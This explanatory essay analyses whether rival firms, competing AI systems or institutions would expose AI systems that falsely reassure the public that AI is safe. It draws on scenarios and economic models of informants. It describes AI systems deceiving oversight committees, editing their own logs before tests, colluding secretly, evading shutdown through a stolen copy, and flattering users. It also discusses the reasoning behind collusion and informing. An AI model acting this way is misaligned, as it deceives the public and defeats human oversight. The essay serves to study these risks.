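# Whether Rival Firms, Competing AI Systems and Human Institutions Would Expose Coordinated AI Manipulation

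## What it would take for someone to expose a campaign of reassurance

Pacification is a sustained effort by one or more artificial intelligence (AI) systems to convince people, falsely, that AI is under control and things are going well. It offers a route to power without force, because people who believe that all is well do not switch systems off or demand new laws. A common reply is that such an effort could not last because someone would expose it, perhaps a rival firm, another AI system, a journalist, an auditor, an insider or a foreign state.

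### Three versions of pacification

In the simplest version there is one deceiver, either an AI system that hides its own aims or an owner who uses the system to hide his. AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, describes an American company, OpenBrain, whose systems become misaligned, pursuing aims their makers did not intend. The last of them, Agent-5, can predict what evidence would lead the company's oversight committee to stop the project, and it ensures that none appears, while evidence that encourages trust arrives promptly and well presented. Agent-5 relies on ordinary lobbying and office politics, which it does better than any human, and not on any hypnotic power of persuasion. Its audience had also decided months earlier that things were probably fine.

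A second version involves collusion, in which two or more AI systems act together against the interests or instructions of the people they serve, with or without an explicit agreement. Later in AI 2027, the Chinese system DeepCent-2 works out what Agent-5 is doing, because it would do the same in its place. No other party understands, and DeepCent-2 makes a deal with Agent-5 instead of warning anyone. The public sees a peace treaty between the United States and China. In *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, a 2026 scenario written with the AI Futures Project team, an American and a Chinese system also join forces without either government's knowledge. People disagree about whether real systems would collude like this.

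Reassurance can arise without anyone planning it. *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (Christiano, 2021) imagines a society that hands its factories, investments and defences to AI systems and judges those systems by their results. Whenever a fraud or a faked report comes to light, people penalise the system responsible and add more sensors and audits. The result is a huge apparatus "designed to make sure that there are never any reports of trouble". At first, preventing reports of trouble is nearly the same as preventing trouble. Once machines build the sensors and write the audits, trouble can go unreported without any human being able to tell.

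A more everyday campaign of reassurance would depend on sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with, flatter or reassure its user more than the facts warrant. If every product reassures its users because contented users stay, the general calm results from many small efforts that nobody coordinated. Economists would recognise this as a common bias. Comparing competitors does not reveal the distortion because they all share it.

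The work of exposing misleading reassurance depends on how it arises. If there is a single deceiver, its rivals are still free to speak. If AI systems collude, those that might have been best at noticing the deception won't help expose it. If nobody planned the reassurance, there is no incriminating memo to leak and no conspirator with a bad conscience. The exposer would have to show that an entire industry's reassuring output is misleading, which is closer to making a scientific claim than to breaking a news story.

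All of these are stories, and their writers chose the events. AI 2027 compares its task to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player. Scenarios can show that a sequence of events is coherent, but they give very little evidence of how likely it is.

### The case for exposure

A deceiver must silence everyone who could expose the deception for as long as it runs, because one successful exposure is enough to end it. Those people and institutions want different things, so no single method works on all of them. Money might quiet a firm but not an enemy government, and a threat that stops an employee may not reach a reporter abroad. The risk of exposure also accumulates over time. For example, a 5 per cent chance each year adds up to about 64 per cent over twenty years.

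Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, put a related argument into mathematics. Let *p* be the chance that one conspirator gives the secret away in a unit of time, on purpose or by accident, and let *N* be the number of conspirators. The chance that at least one of them does so is

φ = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

and, if *N* stays constant, the chance that the secret is out by time *t* is

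*L*(*t*) = 1 − e^(−φ*t*).

Grimes estimated *p* from three real scandals. Popular Science's *How Many Co-Conspirators Can You Have Before Your Secret Leaks?* reports that the Tuskegee experiment, in which American health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated, stayed hidden for nearly 25 years. It says the NSA's PRISM surveillance programme and a scandal over FBI forensics each took about six years to surface. Grimes resolved every doubt in the conspirators' favour and arrived at 1 in 250,000 per conspirator per unit of time.

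Grimes concludes that conspiracies of 1,000 people or more quickly become untenable. "Quickly" looks too strong for a group of 1,000 on the paper's estimate of *p*, which Grimes meant as a best case for the secret-keepers. If *p* is a yearly rate, 1,000 conspirators run a risk of exposure of about 0.4 per cent a year, or roughly 10 per cent over 25 years. The conclusion is much safer for 100,000 conspirators, whose yearly risk is about a third. The true *p* may be higher than the estimate. However, the sample biases the estimate upward, because it could not include a conspiracy that never came out.

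The bigger difficulty in applying this to AI is that *N* counts the people who know the secret. An AI deceiver might need a handful of human accomplices or none, and the chance of a leak falls to zero as *N* does. Counting copies of the AI as conspirators doesn't solve the problem, because the model treats leaks as independent events and copies of one system share their training and aims. In AI 2027, for example, the 400,000 copies of Agent-5 work as a near-perfect hive mind. In the exposure argument's favor, Grimes also left out journalists and other outsiders who might uncover a secret without a leak, and most of those who could expose an AI would be outsiders of that kind.

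Grimes's *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (2021) assumes that a single leak is enough to expose a conspiracy. In the AI 2027 scenario, a leak is not enough. A whistleblower gives the *New York Times* an internal memo on the misalignment of Agent-4, the predecessor of Agent-5. The story causes a public backlash, and Congress issues subpoenas. The oversight committee then hears that the evidence is inconclusive and that China is two months behind, and it votes 6–4 to keep using the system.

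### The exposure chain

Between the first suspicion and a public that knows the truth, an exposer must complete five steps:

1. notice that something is wrong;
2. want to tell;
3. hold evidence that others can check;
4. reach an audience;
5. be believed.

Failure at any step ends the attempt, and no exposer looks strong at all five.

Insiders at a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general AI models, are well placed to notice a campaign of reassurance because they see the internal tests and records. A rival AI system can read far more of another system's output than any person could, but it may still miss the campaign if the two have correlated errors, meaning they tend to be wrong on the same questions in the same way. Auditors depend on what the developer shows them, and in the 2026 scenario Agent-4 edits its own logs before the official tests begin. Journalists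 are rarely the first to notice and usually need a source.

Journalists have the strongest motive to expose a campaign of reassurance, because disclosure is their job. A hostile government also has a motive, but it may prefer to keep what it knows secret. A rival firm has mixed incentives, because it would like to embarrass a competitor but sells a similar product to the same nervous public. Insiders risk their careers. OpenBrain sidelines or fires employees who sympathise with AI safety, for fear that they will talk. A rival AI is the least predictable. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a forum essay that addresses the exposure argument directly, points out that a second AI must both want to expose the lie and be able to, and suggests that neither is likely by default.

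Insiders and auditors are best placed to provide checkable evidence, since they can produce documents and test results. A rival firm can publish prompts for anyone to rerun, provided the product is public and misbehaves when prompted. Intelligence services often cannot show their evidence without revealing how they got it. Even good access may not be enough. OpenBrain's researchers have probes, detectors that read a model's internal activity, and these keep signalling that Agent-4 is thinking about deception and takeover. But the probes also give false alarms, so a colleague who prefers to carry on can dismiss every signal as another false alarm.

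Newspapers and governments can reach an audience easily, and an insider can reach one through a newspaper. Reaching an audience could become harder for everybody at once if people start getting their news through AI assistants. The forum essay describes an assistant that does not show its user the inconvenient article, or summarises it uncharitably. It also describes a politician who meets a false claim "already corroborated by six other sources", all of which lead back to the same AI.

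An auditor known for neutrality has the best chance of being believed. People can attribute a rival firm's accusation to self-interest and a foreign state's to hostility. In the 2026 scenario, American testers conclude that Agent-4 is probably misaligned, but Chinese experts, steered by their own compromised AI, suspect that Washington condemned the system because it would not serve American ambitions. Christiano's story describes a bleaker possibility, in which people still train watchdog systems to look for danger, but a system trained to find frightening things will always find some, and after enough false alarms nobody can tell which warnings are real.

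Exposure sometimes succeeds in these stories. In *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, a leaked memo prompts the American government to have Agent-4 and an honest rival, Elara-3, test each other. Human scientists find the results ambiguous because of the edited logs, but the White House still concludes that Agent-4 is more likely than not to be misaligned and orders it shut down. So an exposer may not need proof, only enough evidence to persuade officials to act. But Agent-4 has already let Chinese hackers steal a copy of it, so the shutdown comes too late to contain it.

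### A worked example

Nobody has measured the probabilities, but suppose an exposer has a 0.8 chance of completing each step, given that it completed the ones before. Its chance of completing all five is 0.8^5, or about 0.33, so it would fail about two times in three despite being likely to complete each step.

Suppose there are five such exposers, each succeeding or failing independently. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.33)^5, or about 0.86. This is the exposure argument in numerical form, and it is strong on these assumptions.

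But some steps may succeed or fail for all five exposers together, because they depend on the same detection methods, the same channels to the public and the same public mood. Suppose this is true of noticing, reaching an audience and being believed. The chance that all three succeed is 0.8^3, or 0.512. Each exposer must also want to tell and have the evidence, which has a probability of 0.64, and the chance that at least one of the five meets both conditions is about 99 per cent. The overall chance of exposure is therefore about 0.51.

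| Chance of success at each step | One exposer | Five independent exposers | Five exposers that share three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.86 | 0.51 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.99 | 0.73 |

If each step has a 0.8 chance of succeeding, adding more linked exposers barely helps, since even a million of them could not raise the chance of exposure above 0.512. Two fully independent exposers reach 0.55. Independence matters more than number, at least when the individual steps are fairly likely to succeed. If each step has only a 0.5 chance, even five independent exposers usually fail, and the steps themselves need improving first.

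The example is crude and could err in either direction. Good evidence makes an exposer easier to believe, so an exposer that succeeds at one step is probably more likely to succeed at the others, which would raise its overall chance above 0.33. Exposers can also try again next year, which helps a great deal if they failed through bad luck but hardly at all if they need a detection method that nobody has invented.

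Potential exposers can become linked through capture, in which the party a watchdog should watch controls it through money, access or dependence. Besley and Prat (2006), in *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand?*, modelled how a government can shape the news without censorship by keeping a "cozy" relationship with the media, and how the structure of the media market affects its ability to do so. Drawing on that work, Kennedy and Prat (2019) say that a more concentrated media industry is more vulnerable to capture. Ten newspapers with one owner offer little more protection against capture than one newspaper. Something similar may apply to ten AI products built on one underlying model, and perhaps to separately built models. Christiano's talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* argues that many systems may fail at the same time, rather than a single one that the others could report.

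### Evidence without a documented case

Nobody has documented a campaign of reassurance by an AI system, which could mean that none has taken place or that one has worked. The evidence on exposure is therefore all indirect. Economic models can show the conditions under which rivals reveal the truth, but not whether AI developers or AI systems meet them. Experiments test exposure more directly, because researchers can measure how often one model catches another's fault or how well a human judge picks the right side. But they use the models of a particular year, usually on questions whose answers the researchers already know.

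The record of real AI incidents shows who noticed and who spoke up, but it includes only the incidents that became public. Histories of corporate fraud and bought media offer real stakes and decades of hindsight, although the deceivers in them were human and needed human accomplices. Surveys can record whom people say they would trust, but not what they would do on reading that the assistant they use every day has been misleading them.

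## Economic models of rival informants

Since the 1980s, economists have modelled a listener who must make a decision and learn the facts from informants who want to influence that decision. Examples include a judge hearing two lawyers and a patient reading two drug companies' leaflets. In the case of pacification, the listener is the public, and the informants are AI systems and the firms that build them. The models give fairly exact conditions under which competition between informants reveals the truth.

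### Informants with proof

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, studied informants who provide verifiable information, so they can withhold facts but cannot lie successfully. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, summarize one of the results, which is that all information is revealed if, in each possible state of the world, some informant wants that state known. If the listener were about to conclude anything other than the truth, that informant would produce the proof, and the others could not prevent this by staying silent.

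One willing informant with proof is therefore enough, no matter how many others would prefer silence. But there must be a willing informant in every possible state of the world, including the worst ones. A firm would want people to know if only a rival's model is unsafe, but it may prefer that nobody finds out if all the models, including its own, share the fault.

Milgrom and Roberts also found that competition may be unnecessary if the listener is sophisticated and knows both which facts matter and what the informant wants. Suppose a seller can prove his product's safety grade, from 1 to 10. A seller with a 10 shows it. Buyers can then infer that a silent seller has at most a 9, so a seller with a 9 shows his grade too, and so on until only a seller with a 1 stays silent. This works only if buyers know that the grade exists and that the seller could have shown it. Most people don't know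 which internal tests an AI developer has run, so they can infer little from a missing result.

Competition among informants is not generally enough for an uninformed or unsophisticated listener. It can make up for her lack of knowledge or sophistication if the informants' interests are opposed enough, or if she is trying to serve those interests herself. Otherwise she needs both rival informants and a habit of asking what they have left out. How much competition helps the general public therefore depends heavily on how opposed the informants' interests are.

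### Two drug companies

Firms can compete hard for customers and still not want to inform them. In an example from Gentzkow and Kamenica, two companies each make a drug that has a 20 per cent chance of working well for any given consumer. Half the consumers always buy whichever drug looks better. The other half buy it only if it is more likely than not to work for them. Each company chooses whether to stay silent or let every consumer find out how well its drug would work for them. The table gives the share of all consumers who buy from each company, with company 1 first.

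| | Company 2 stays silent | Company 2 discloses |
|---|---|---|
| Company 1 stays silent | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.40, 0.20 |
| Company 1 discloses | 0.20, 0.40 | 0.34, 0.34 |

If both companies stay silent, they split the consumers who always buy, and the choosy ones buy nothing. If only company 1 discloses, it wins the 20 per cent of consumers for whom its drug works, but loses everyone else who always buys, 40 per cent of the market, to company 2, whose untested drug might still work. If both disclose, 36 per cent of the choosy consumers find a drug that works for them, which raises each company's share of the market from 0.25 to 0.34.

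Silence is the dominant strategy, meaning that a company does better by staying silent whatever the other does. If its rival is silent, it earns 0.25 by staying silent and 0.20 by disclosing. If its rival discloses, it earns 0.40 by staying silent and 0.34 by disclosing. Both companies therefore stay silent, although each would sell more if both disclosed. A cartel maximising their joint sales would choose disclosure, so consumers in this market know less under competition than they would under a cartel.

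The result reverses if each company can also test its rival's drug. With the same figures, a company that exposes its rival raises its own share from 0.25 to 0.40 if the rival has kept quiet, and from 0.20 to 0.34 if the rival has already exposed it. Each company therefore exposes the other, and full disclosure is an equilibrium, meaning that neither company gains by changing only its own choice.

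Any AI firm can buy access to a competitor's public product and test it, as in the second version of the example. But it cannot inspect the competitor's unreleased models, training records or internal test results, so it can disclose that kind of information only about itself.

### What one informant can reveal alone

Gentzkow and Kamenica turned the example into a general condition, which they call Blackwell-connectedness after the statistician David Blackwell. It holds if each informant, whatever the others disclose, can alone give the listener any fuller information that the whole group could provide. Under this condition, informants acting as a cartel would never tell the listener more than they would when competing, whatever their preferences. If a cartel would tell more, at least one member must prefer the fuller disclosure, and that member could make it alone. When the condition fails,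 a cartel would disclose more than competitors for some sets of preferences.

The result compares competition with a cartel, which may not want to tell the truth. If every informant loses by disclosure, the cartel stays silent, and the competitors can too. In the model, when all informants have the same access, a level of disclosure is stable if none of them would gain by adding to it. Full disclosure is also stable, because if two informants each disclose everything, neither can undo it alone. But informants who all dislike disclosure would prefer the silent equilibrium.

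Limited access can restrict what even an eager informant reveals. In another of the paper's examples, a food company that uses genetically modified ingredients wants the public to know how safe they are, while a competitor that avoids them gains a little from the doubt. If the first company can run conclusive tests, it does. If each company can run only a limited number, the first runs all it can, the second runs none, and the public learns less than it would if the two acted as a cartel. Informants who each hold only part of a story can also fail to come forward. Gentzkow and Kamenica describe firms that would all like the public to know two facts but would rather it knew neither than only one. If each firm can reveal only one fact, they may all stay silent.

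Journalists face a similar problem in the paper's model of breaking news, where each of two outlets can publish at once using public information or take longer and check. Checking produces a better report, but the delay can show the audience that the outlet's reporters are slow. Unless the outlets care enough about informing the public for its own sake, both rush. An embargo on early publication makes careful reporting more likely but does not guarantee it.

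Conflict between two informants can be modelled by giving them payoffs of *f* + *bg* and *f* − *bg*, where *f* is an interest they share, *g* is one on which they are opposed, and *b* is the size of the conflict. If the situation is Blackwell-connected and everyone has the same access, neither increasing *b* nor adding informants makes the least informative equilibrium less informative. If the informants' interests are strictly zero-sum, so that one's gain is always another's loss, they reveal as much as they can.

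All these results rest on assumptions that may not hold for AI. In the model, every disclosure is public and free, and no informant can drown out another with useless messages. An AI system that can write a million articles could bury a true report. The informants also make their choices at the same time. If they take turns, each may keep quiet about the others for fear of what the others would reveal in reply. Two developers who know of each other's failures could both stay silent in this way without discussing it.

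Another difficulty is that an insider who speaks out may lose a career. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) found in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* that when proving something is difficult or risky, informants tend to disclose less if others disclose more, and an additional informant can leave the listener worse off. When concealing or falsifying information is difficult or risky instead, disclosure by one informant encourages the others to disclose more. Making it harder or riskier to lie may therefore help the listener more than adding truthful informants.

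### Competition among misaligned AI systems

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) apply this line of work to AI in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*. They ask whether a user can do as well with several misaligned systems as with one perfectly aligned system. The strategic players can be the companies or the AI systems themselves.

Let *u*(*a*, *y*) be the user's utility, a number for how well she does if she takes action *a* when the true state of the world is *y*. Let *U*ᵢ(*a*, *y*) be the utility of system *i*, which also depends on what the user does. The paper's condition is that some weighted average of the systems' utilities comes close to the user's:

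max |*w*₁*U*₁(*a*, *y*) + … + *w*ₖ*U*ₖ(*a*, *y*) + *c* − *u*(*a*, *y*)| ≤ ε

The maximum runs over every action and every state. The weights *w* are zero or positive and sum to one, *c* is any constant, and ε is the largest error. Geometrically, the user's utility lies in or near the convex hull of the systems' utilities (the set of all their weighted averages), even if no single system resembles the user.

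The paper's example is a doctor who consults medical AI systems, each sponsored by a drug company. Each system's utility is higher when the patient recovers and when the doctor prescribes its sponsor's drug. Suppose there are three companies, and each system gets a bonus of 0.3 when the doctor picks its sponsor's drug. The average of the three utilities is then the patient's benefit plus 0.1, whichever drug she picks. Because the 0.1 is the same for every choice, *c* removes it, and the condition holds exactly even though all three systems are biased.

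In the main model, each company commits in advance to how its system will respond in any conversation, much as a company releases a model with fixed weights. All the systems see the same evidence. The user knows how each will respond, talks to all of them and draws the correct conclusions. Theorem 1 assumes that one perfectly aligned system could lead her to the best action given everything she and the systems know. Under that assumption, she does at most 2ε worse in any equilibrium than she would with the aligned system.

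In the proof, any system could switch to giving the user all the help she needs, and she would then act the same way whichever system switched. In equilibrium, switching wouldn't raise any system's utility, so it wouldn't raise the weighted average of their utilities either. That average is within ε of the user's own utility, so the switch could raise hers only slightly.

Theorems 2 and 5 cover a user who makes mistakes. She honestly reports her current estimates in each round of conversation, and she chooses better-looking actions more often but doesn't always choose the best. Theorem 2 assumes only that an aligned system could teach her roughly how good each action is. Theorem 5 derives this from the assumption that what the user knows adds less once she has learned what the systems know. Her mistakes and imperfect communication each weaken the guarantee a little. In practice the guarantee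 is very weak, because by the paper's formulas a user with two options needs about 120 trillion rounds of conversation to estimate their value to within 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence. Real conversations might converge far sooner, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

Theorem 6 drops the assumptions about evidence and changes how the user chooses. She evaluates every system and then uses only the one that would serve her best, as an employer might after a trial period. She again ends up at most 2ε below the aligned benchmark. However, the evaluation must show how each system will behave later, so the guarantee would not hold if a system behaved well during the trial and differently afterwards.

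Each company must also take the others into account. In the paper's example, a judge hears a prosecutor and a defence lawyer whose utilities add up to the judge's own. The defendant is guilty with a probability of two-thirds. If each lawyer argues as though the other did not exist, the prosecutor says nothing useful, because the judge would convict anyway. The defence lawyer makes half the guilty cases look just doubtful enough to win an acquittal. The judge's expected payoff is 5/3, against 2 with full information. Asking several AI systems the same question therefore guarantees little if their makers never expected users to compare the answers.

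### What the experiments measured

Collina and colleagues tested whether a weighted average of AI systems can match a target that no single system matches. In one experiment, GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored 1,000 moral scenarios while playing an everyday person, and its scores stood in for the human user's. The model then rescored them under 100 reworded versions of the prompt. The best weighted average of these 100 sets of scores had about 52 per cent less squared error than the best single set. In a second experiment, the target was real people's average film ratings, and the reduction was 71 to 75 per cent. On American opinion surveys, mixtures of nine language models matched individual respondents better than any one model did.

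The moral test could not have detected a common bias, because the same model served as both the stand-in for the human and the systems under test. The film test is more informative. A simple average of all 100 versions did worse than the best single version. If the versions' errors had been independent and centred on the human ratings, averaging would have cancelled most of them, so the versions probably shared some errors. The experiments measure average error, whereas the theorems' condition limits the largest error over every action and state. A mixture could therefore do well on average and still fail in the one case where the user ought to switch a system off.

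The paper also reports simulations of the trial-period game with five or six systems and a few states and actions. The user always did at least as well as the theory predicts and usually better, and adding a second system often helped a lot. The paper calls its experiments "very simple and stylized" and acknowledges that the theory relies on equilibria that are hard to compute and on a user who reasons optimally.

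### A bias that every system shares

Collina and colleagues give a reason to expect their condition to hold often. If every developer aims at the user's utility but makes random errors, the errors average out. By their formula, with ten possible actions and ten states, 415 systems are enough to reduce ε to 0.1 with 95 per cent probability. The calculation assumes that the errors are independent and centred on the user's true utility, so it would not apply if the errors were correlated or shared a common bias.

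The effect of a common bias follows from their definition in a few lines, although the derivation is not in their paper. Suppose every system pursues the user's goal plus the same distortion, so that *U*ᵢ = *u* + *d* for all of them. Because the weights sum to one, every weighted average is

*w*₁*U*₁ + … + *w*ₖ*U*ₖ = *u* + *d*.

If *d* is constant, *c* cancels it and no harm follows. If *d* varies with the user's action, no choice of weights removes it. The best *c* can only split the difference, which gives

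ε = (max *d* − min *d*) / 2.

Under the 2ε guarantee, the user can then lose as much as the full range of the distortion. The number of systems does not appear in the formula, so a thousand systems give the same guarantee as one. Each system may also have distortions of its own, which can cancel out, but the shared distortion *d* remains. The paper also allows weights that don't sum to one, but these remove the distortion completely only if *d* is a rescaled copy of the user's goal.

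If the doctor can also prescribe nothing, even her three systems share a bias toward prescribing, because on average they gain 0.1 if she prescribes any drug and nothing if she prescribes none. Their rivalry keeps her from choosing the wrong brand, but not from prescribing too much.

A weak guarantee does not prove that the user will suffer, so a simple example of pacification is useful. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that an AI system is dangerous. The user can keep using AI or stop, and every system receives an extra payoff of 0.3 if she continues.

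| State and action | User's utility | Each system's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous, user stops | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Dangerous, user carries on | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Safe, user stops | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Safe, user carries on | 0.7 | 1.0 |

With no information, the user carries on, because that gives her 0.61 on average and stopping gives her 0.53. If she knew whether there was danger, she would stop when there was and average 0.67. But every system prefers her to carry on either way, so none gains by breaking its silence. Silence is therefore an equilibrium however many systems there are, and it requires no secret agreement.

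Suppose one system with the opposite bias joins the others and gets 0.3 extra if the user stops. Giving it half the weight and splitting the other half among the rest makes the distortions cancel, so ε is zero and, by Theorem 1, the user gets her full 0.67 in every equilibrium. The new system gains by revealing danger, and the others gain by proving safety whenever it exaggerates. A single dissenter can therefore be enough, even among many reassuring systems. But the model assumes that the dissenter sees the same evidence as the others and that the user listens to it, and a real dissenter would have to secure both.

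Older work on experts who give advice without proof supports the same conclusion. Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *A Model Of Expertise*, found that consulting two experts in turn never helps if both are biased in the same direction and always helps if their biases are opposed. With opposed experts, a longer exchange that allows rebuttal can reveal the whole truth. Proponents of AI debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge, hope for the same result.

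Competition may produce a common bias if customers want one. Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005), in *The Market for News*, modelled newspapers whose readers like to see their beliefs confirmed. On topics where readers share a belief, competing papers cut their prices but all slant their stories towards it. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2008), in *Competition and Truth in the Market for News*, argue that competition between independent owners is effective against distortions that begin with the supplier, such as an owner's wish to suppress a story. They find that more competition may or may not help when consumers want the distortion. If AI users mostly want reassurance, the market may not support the one dissenting system that the example depends on.

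## The argument over whether advanced AI systems would side with each other

A dissenting AI system protects users only if it reports the manipulation, and some researchers expect very capable systems to make deals with each other instead. Others think people can prevent such deals. Both sides developed their arguments mainly for the harder problem of using AI systems to guard a hostile AI and stop it from seizing power. Exposing a deception of the public requires less of the guards, because one credible report may be enough.

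### Drexler's case against inevitable collusion

The engineer Eric Drexler argues that people can avoid collusion among AI systems by design. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) restates an idea that, by his account, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky urged him to publish around 1990. He says collusion is not automatic and tends to get harder as the number of systems grows and as their abilities, knowledge and roles become more varied and more opposed. He adds that the people who build the systems can choose these conditions and have ordinary engineering reasons to do so, since anyone who wants reliable answers will want several systems to propose them and different ones to criticise them. Drexler concludes that people could get trustworthy answers from a group of superintelligent systems, which would be far more capable than any human, without trusting any one of them.

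The first two columns of the table give his six conditions. The third compares them with the AI products that the public already uses.

| Collusion is easier with | Collusion is harder with | Public AI products |
|---|---|---|
| Few systems | Many systems | Many products, few frontier developers |
| A plot that survives some defections | A plot that one defection ruins | One credible report could expose a deception |
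| Similar histories and goals | Different histories, opposed goals | Rival firms, but overlapping data and methods |
| Free communication | Limited channels | Many systems have internet access |
| Repeated decisions that others can observe | Single decisions that others can't easily observe | Many chats start afresh, but anyone can query a public model |
| Shared knowledge of the situation | No shared knowledge | Models learn about each other from public text |

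Drexler is describing systems that someone arranges for a purpose, such as a panel of AI advisers with separate critics. Nobody arranges the whole AI market, and most of the rows look mixed at best. The second row most favours exposure, because a group hiding a fact from the public fails if a single member proves it, while a group plotting to seize power might succeed without a few of its members.

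Developers may also have strong reasons to choose the wrong conditions. *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like*, a 2026 forum post, notes that companies train AI agents to work together on coding projects too large for any one of them. The post argues that this will make them good at coordinating in general, because situations where people want coordination look much like situations where they don't. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, 2025) similarly defines collusion as undesirable cooperation. A commenter on the post objects that collusion is a secret agreement, and that developers could probably train systems to avoid those. Such training would help against a pacification plot, which needs secrecy, but it would do less about systems that have agreed on nothing and simply don't raise the subject.

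### The city of sociopaths

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think that AI systems will probably collude once they are capable enough to matter. In *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, part of the book's online supplement, they imagine a city of sociopaths that a few children nominally govern. The sociopaths start out in warring factions, which suits the children. The children also use a chest of treasure to reward any sociopath who informs on a plot, but this probably works only until the sociopaths can take the chest for themselves.

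The story assumes that developers have failed to give any of the systems goals that favour humans. Each system then cooperates only while cooperation benefits it, and humans can offer only what they can defend. Yudkowsky and Soares add that if people use AI systems to find out how to build a superintelligence that reliably serves humanity, success would permanently end those systems' own chance of power. This would be like asking the sociopaths to complete a ritual that makes the children rulers for ever and leaves the sociopaths very little. The sociopaths' reason to settle their differences would be strongest just before they completed the ritual.

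A monitor also has to be capable enough to understand the tricks of the systems it watches, but not so capable that people need to worry about it betraying them too.

The ritual describes most exposures poorly. Revealing a competitor's deception doesn't give humans permanent control, so an AI system that does it may get rid of a rival and keep its own prospects, including the prospect of deceiving people later. But if the report alarmed governments enough to restrict all advanced AI, the informer would lose too. An AI system, like the firms that sell these systems, therefore has more reason to expose a fault that only its rival has than one they share.

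### Deals that leave humans out

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems could overcome the usual risk of betrayal between plotters by reasoning about each other's code. In his example, one AI designs microscopic machines and secretly wants to fill the universe with staples, while the AI that checks its designs secretly wants paperclips. The designer doesn't know what the checker wants, but it commits itself to sharing half the universe with any checker that lets the designs through. If the checker can verify this commitment, it has a reason to approve a dangerous design. Yudkowsky expects twenty superintelligences with different goals to cooperate with each other but not with humanity, because humans can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code and so can't take part in such bargains.

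Code is only one possible basis for trust. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that AI systems might redesign themselves so that others can see they are trustworthy, or jointly oversee the building of a third AI to represent them. Humans could not tell an honest proposal for such an AI from a fraudulent one.

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano replied to Yudkowsky that reasoning about code is unlikely to matter for early cooperation between AI systems, because those systems will probably be very messy inside. He thinks they will have to judge each other by their behaviour, much as humans would. This matters for exposure because exposure is most useful early on, while people can still act on a report.

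Ruthenis (2023), in *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, argues that hostile systems would have ordinary strategic reasons to ally even if they couldn't read each other's code. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most intellectual work.) Ruthenis gives the example of oligarchs who fear and hate each other but still exploit the same population, and argues that powerful parties can bargain with each other faster and in more detail than they can with the weak, so the terms they reach favour the powerful.

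The essay illustrates this with a tribe that tries to play two colonising nations off against each other. It offers to lead one of them into a trap if the other will protect the tribe. The offer is a good one, but the two nations meet many times before the tribe's next audience. One nation hints at the offer to gain an advantage in another dispute. Its rival becomes suspicious, works out the plan and makes a better offer. The tribe isn't there to improve its own offer, so the nations combine against it.

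A commenter objects that real colonial powers fought each other constantly, and that the fate of native peoples varied a great deal, apparently depending partly on which allies they chose. Ruthenis responds by asking how often the colonised ended up better off. Both points seem fair, but the commenter's matters more to whether AI manipulation would be exposed, because rivals who fight over the spoils have reasons to reveal each other's secrets, even if neither cares about the people who learn them.

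However, the colonial story suggests why a rival AI might keep quiet. A system with proof that another is deceiving the public can threaten to reveal it, but only while the proof remains secret. If the deceiver can offer the rival more than humans can, it can secure the rival's silence. DeepCent-2's deal with Agent-5 in AI 2027 is an example.

### The informer's dilemma

Each member of a plot could also tell the humans about it in return for a reward, leaving the other members to face the consequences. *On heterogeneous objectives*, an essay Christiano published on the website Arbital in 2015, uses a small game to show how plotters can resist the temptation to do so.

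Two agents each have a chance to steal a cookie. A successful theft is worth 1. If the other agent interferes, the thief loses 2 and the other gains 1. If they meet only once and can't make binding promises, each will stop the other and no cookies will be stolen. If they meet every day, they can keep a truce in which each lets the other steal as long as the other does the same. Suppose that one breach ends the truce for good. An agent that breaks it gets 2 that day, one from its own theft and one from interfering, and nothing afterwards, while keeping the truce brings 1 every day. The truce is worth keeping if the agent values tomorrow's cookie more than half as much as today's.

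Christiano still doubts that collusion would be hard to prevent, because of how training works. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard method, adjusts a model towards behaviour that would have scored better on the cases it has just seen. If a model checking another's work ignored cheating in the hope of a later favour, it would score worse on those cases than if it had reported the cheating, so training would push it towards reporting. In his 2022 reply, he adds that developers can search for a system that raises compelling objections to other systems' proposals, without relying on its incentives.

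This is a good answer for faults that trainers can recognise and score. The mathematical guarantee behind it assumes that training is simpler than it is in practice, as Christiano acknowledges, and it covers only performance on the training cases. A system that had acquired long-term goals could report every fault its trainers know how to score and still not reveal a deception they have never thought of.

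For such a system the choice does depend on incentives, and a simple inequality captures most of it. Let *V* be the value to the system of its share in a successful plot, and *q* the chance that the plot succeeds if it stays silent. Let *R* be the reward for informing, and *p* the chance that humans can deliver the reward and protect the informer. If a failed plot and an undelivered reward are both worth nothing, informing pays when

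*pR* > *qV*.

Suppose a system gains *V* = 100 if the plot succeeds and *R* = 20 if it informs and humans deliver the reward. If ten other systems each have an independent 20 per cent chance of informing, the plot survives with probability 0.8^10, or about 0.11, so silence has an expected value of about 11. Informing is worth 18 if humans have a 90 per cent chance of delivering the reward, so the system informs. But if each of the others has only a 5 per cent chance of informing, silence is worth about 60 and the system keeps quiet. Each system's choice depends on what it expects the others to do, so suspicion can set off a rush to inform, like a bank run, and confidence can sustain itself in the same way.

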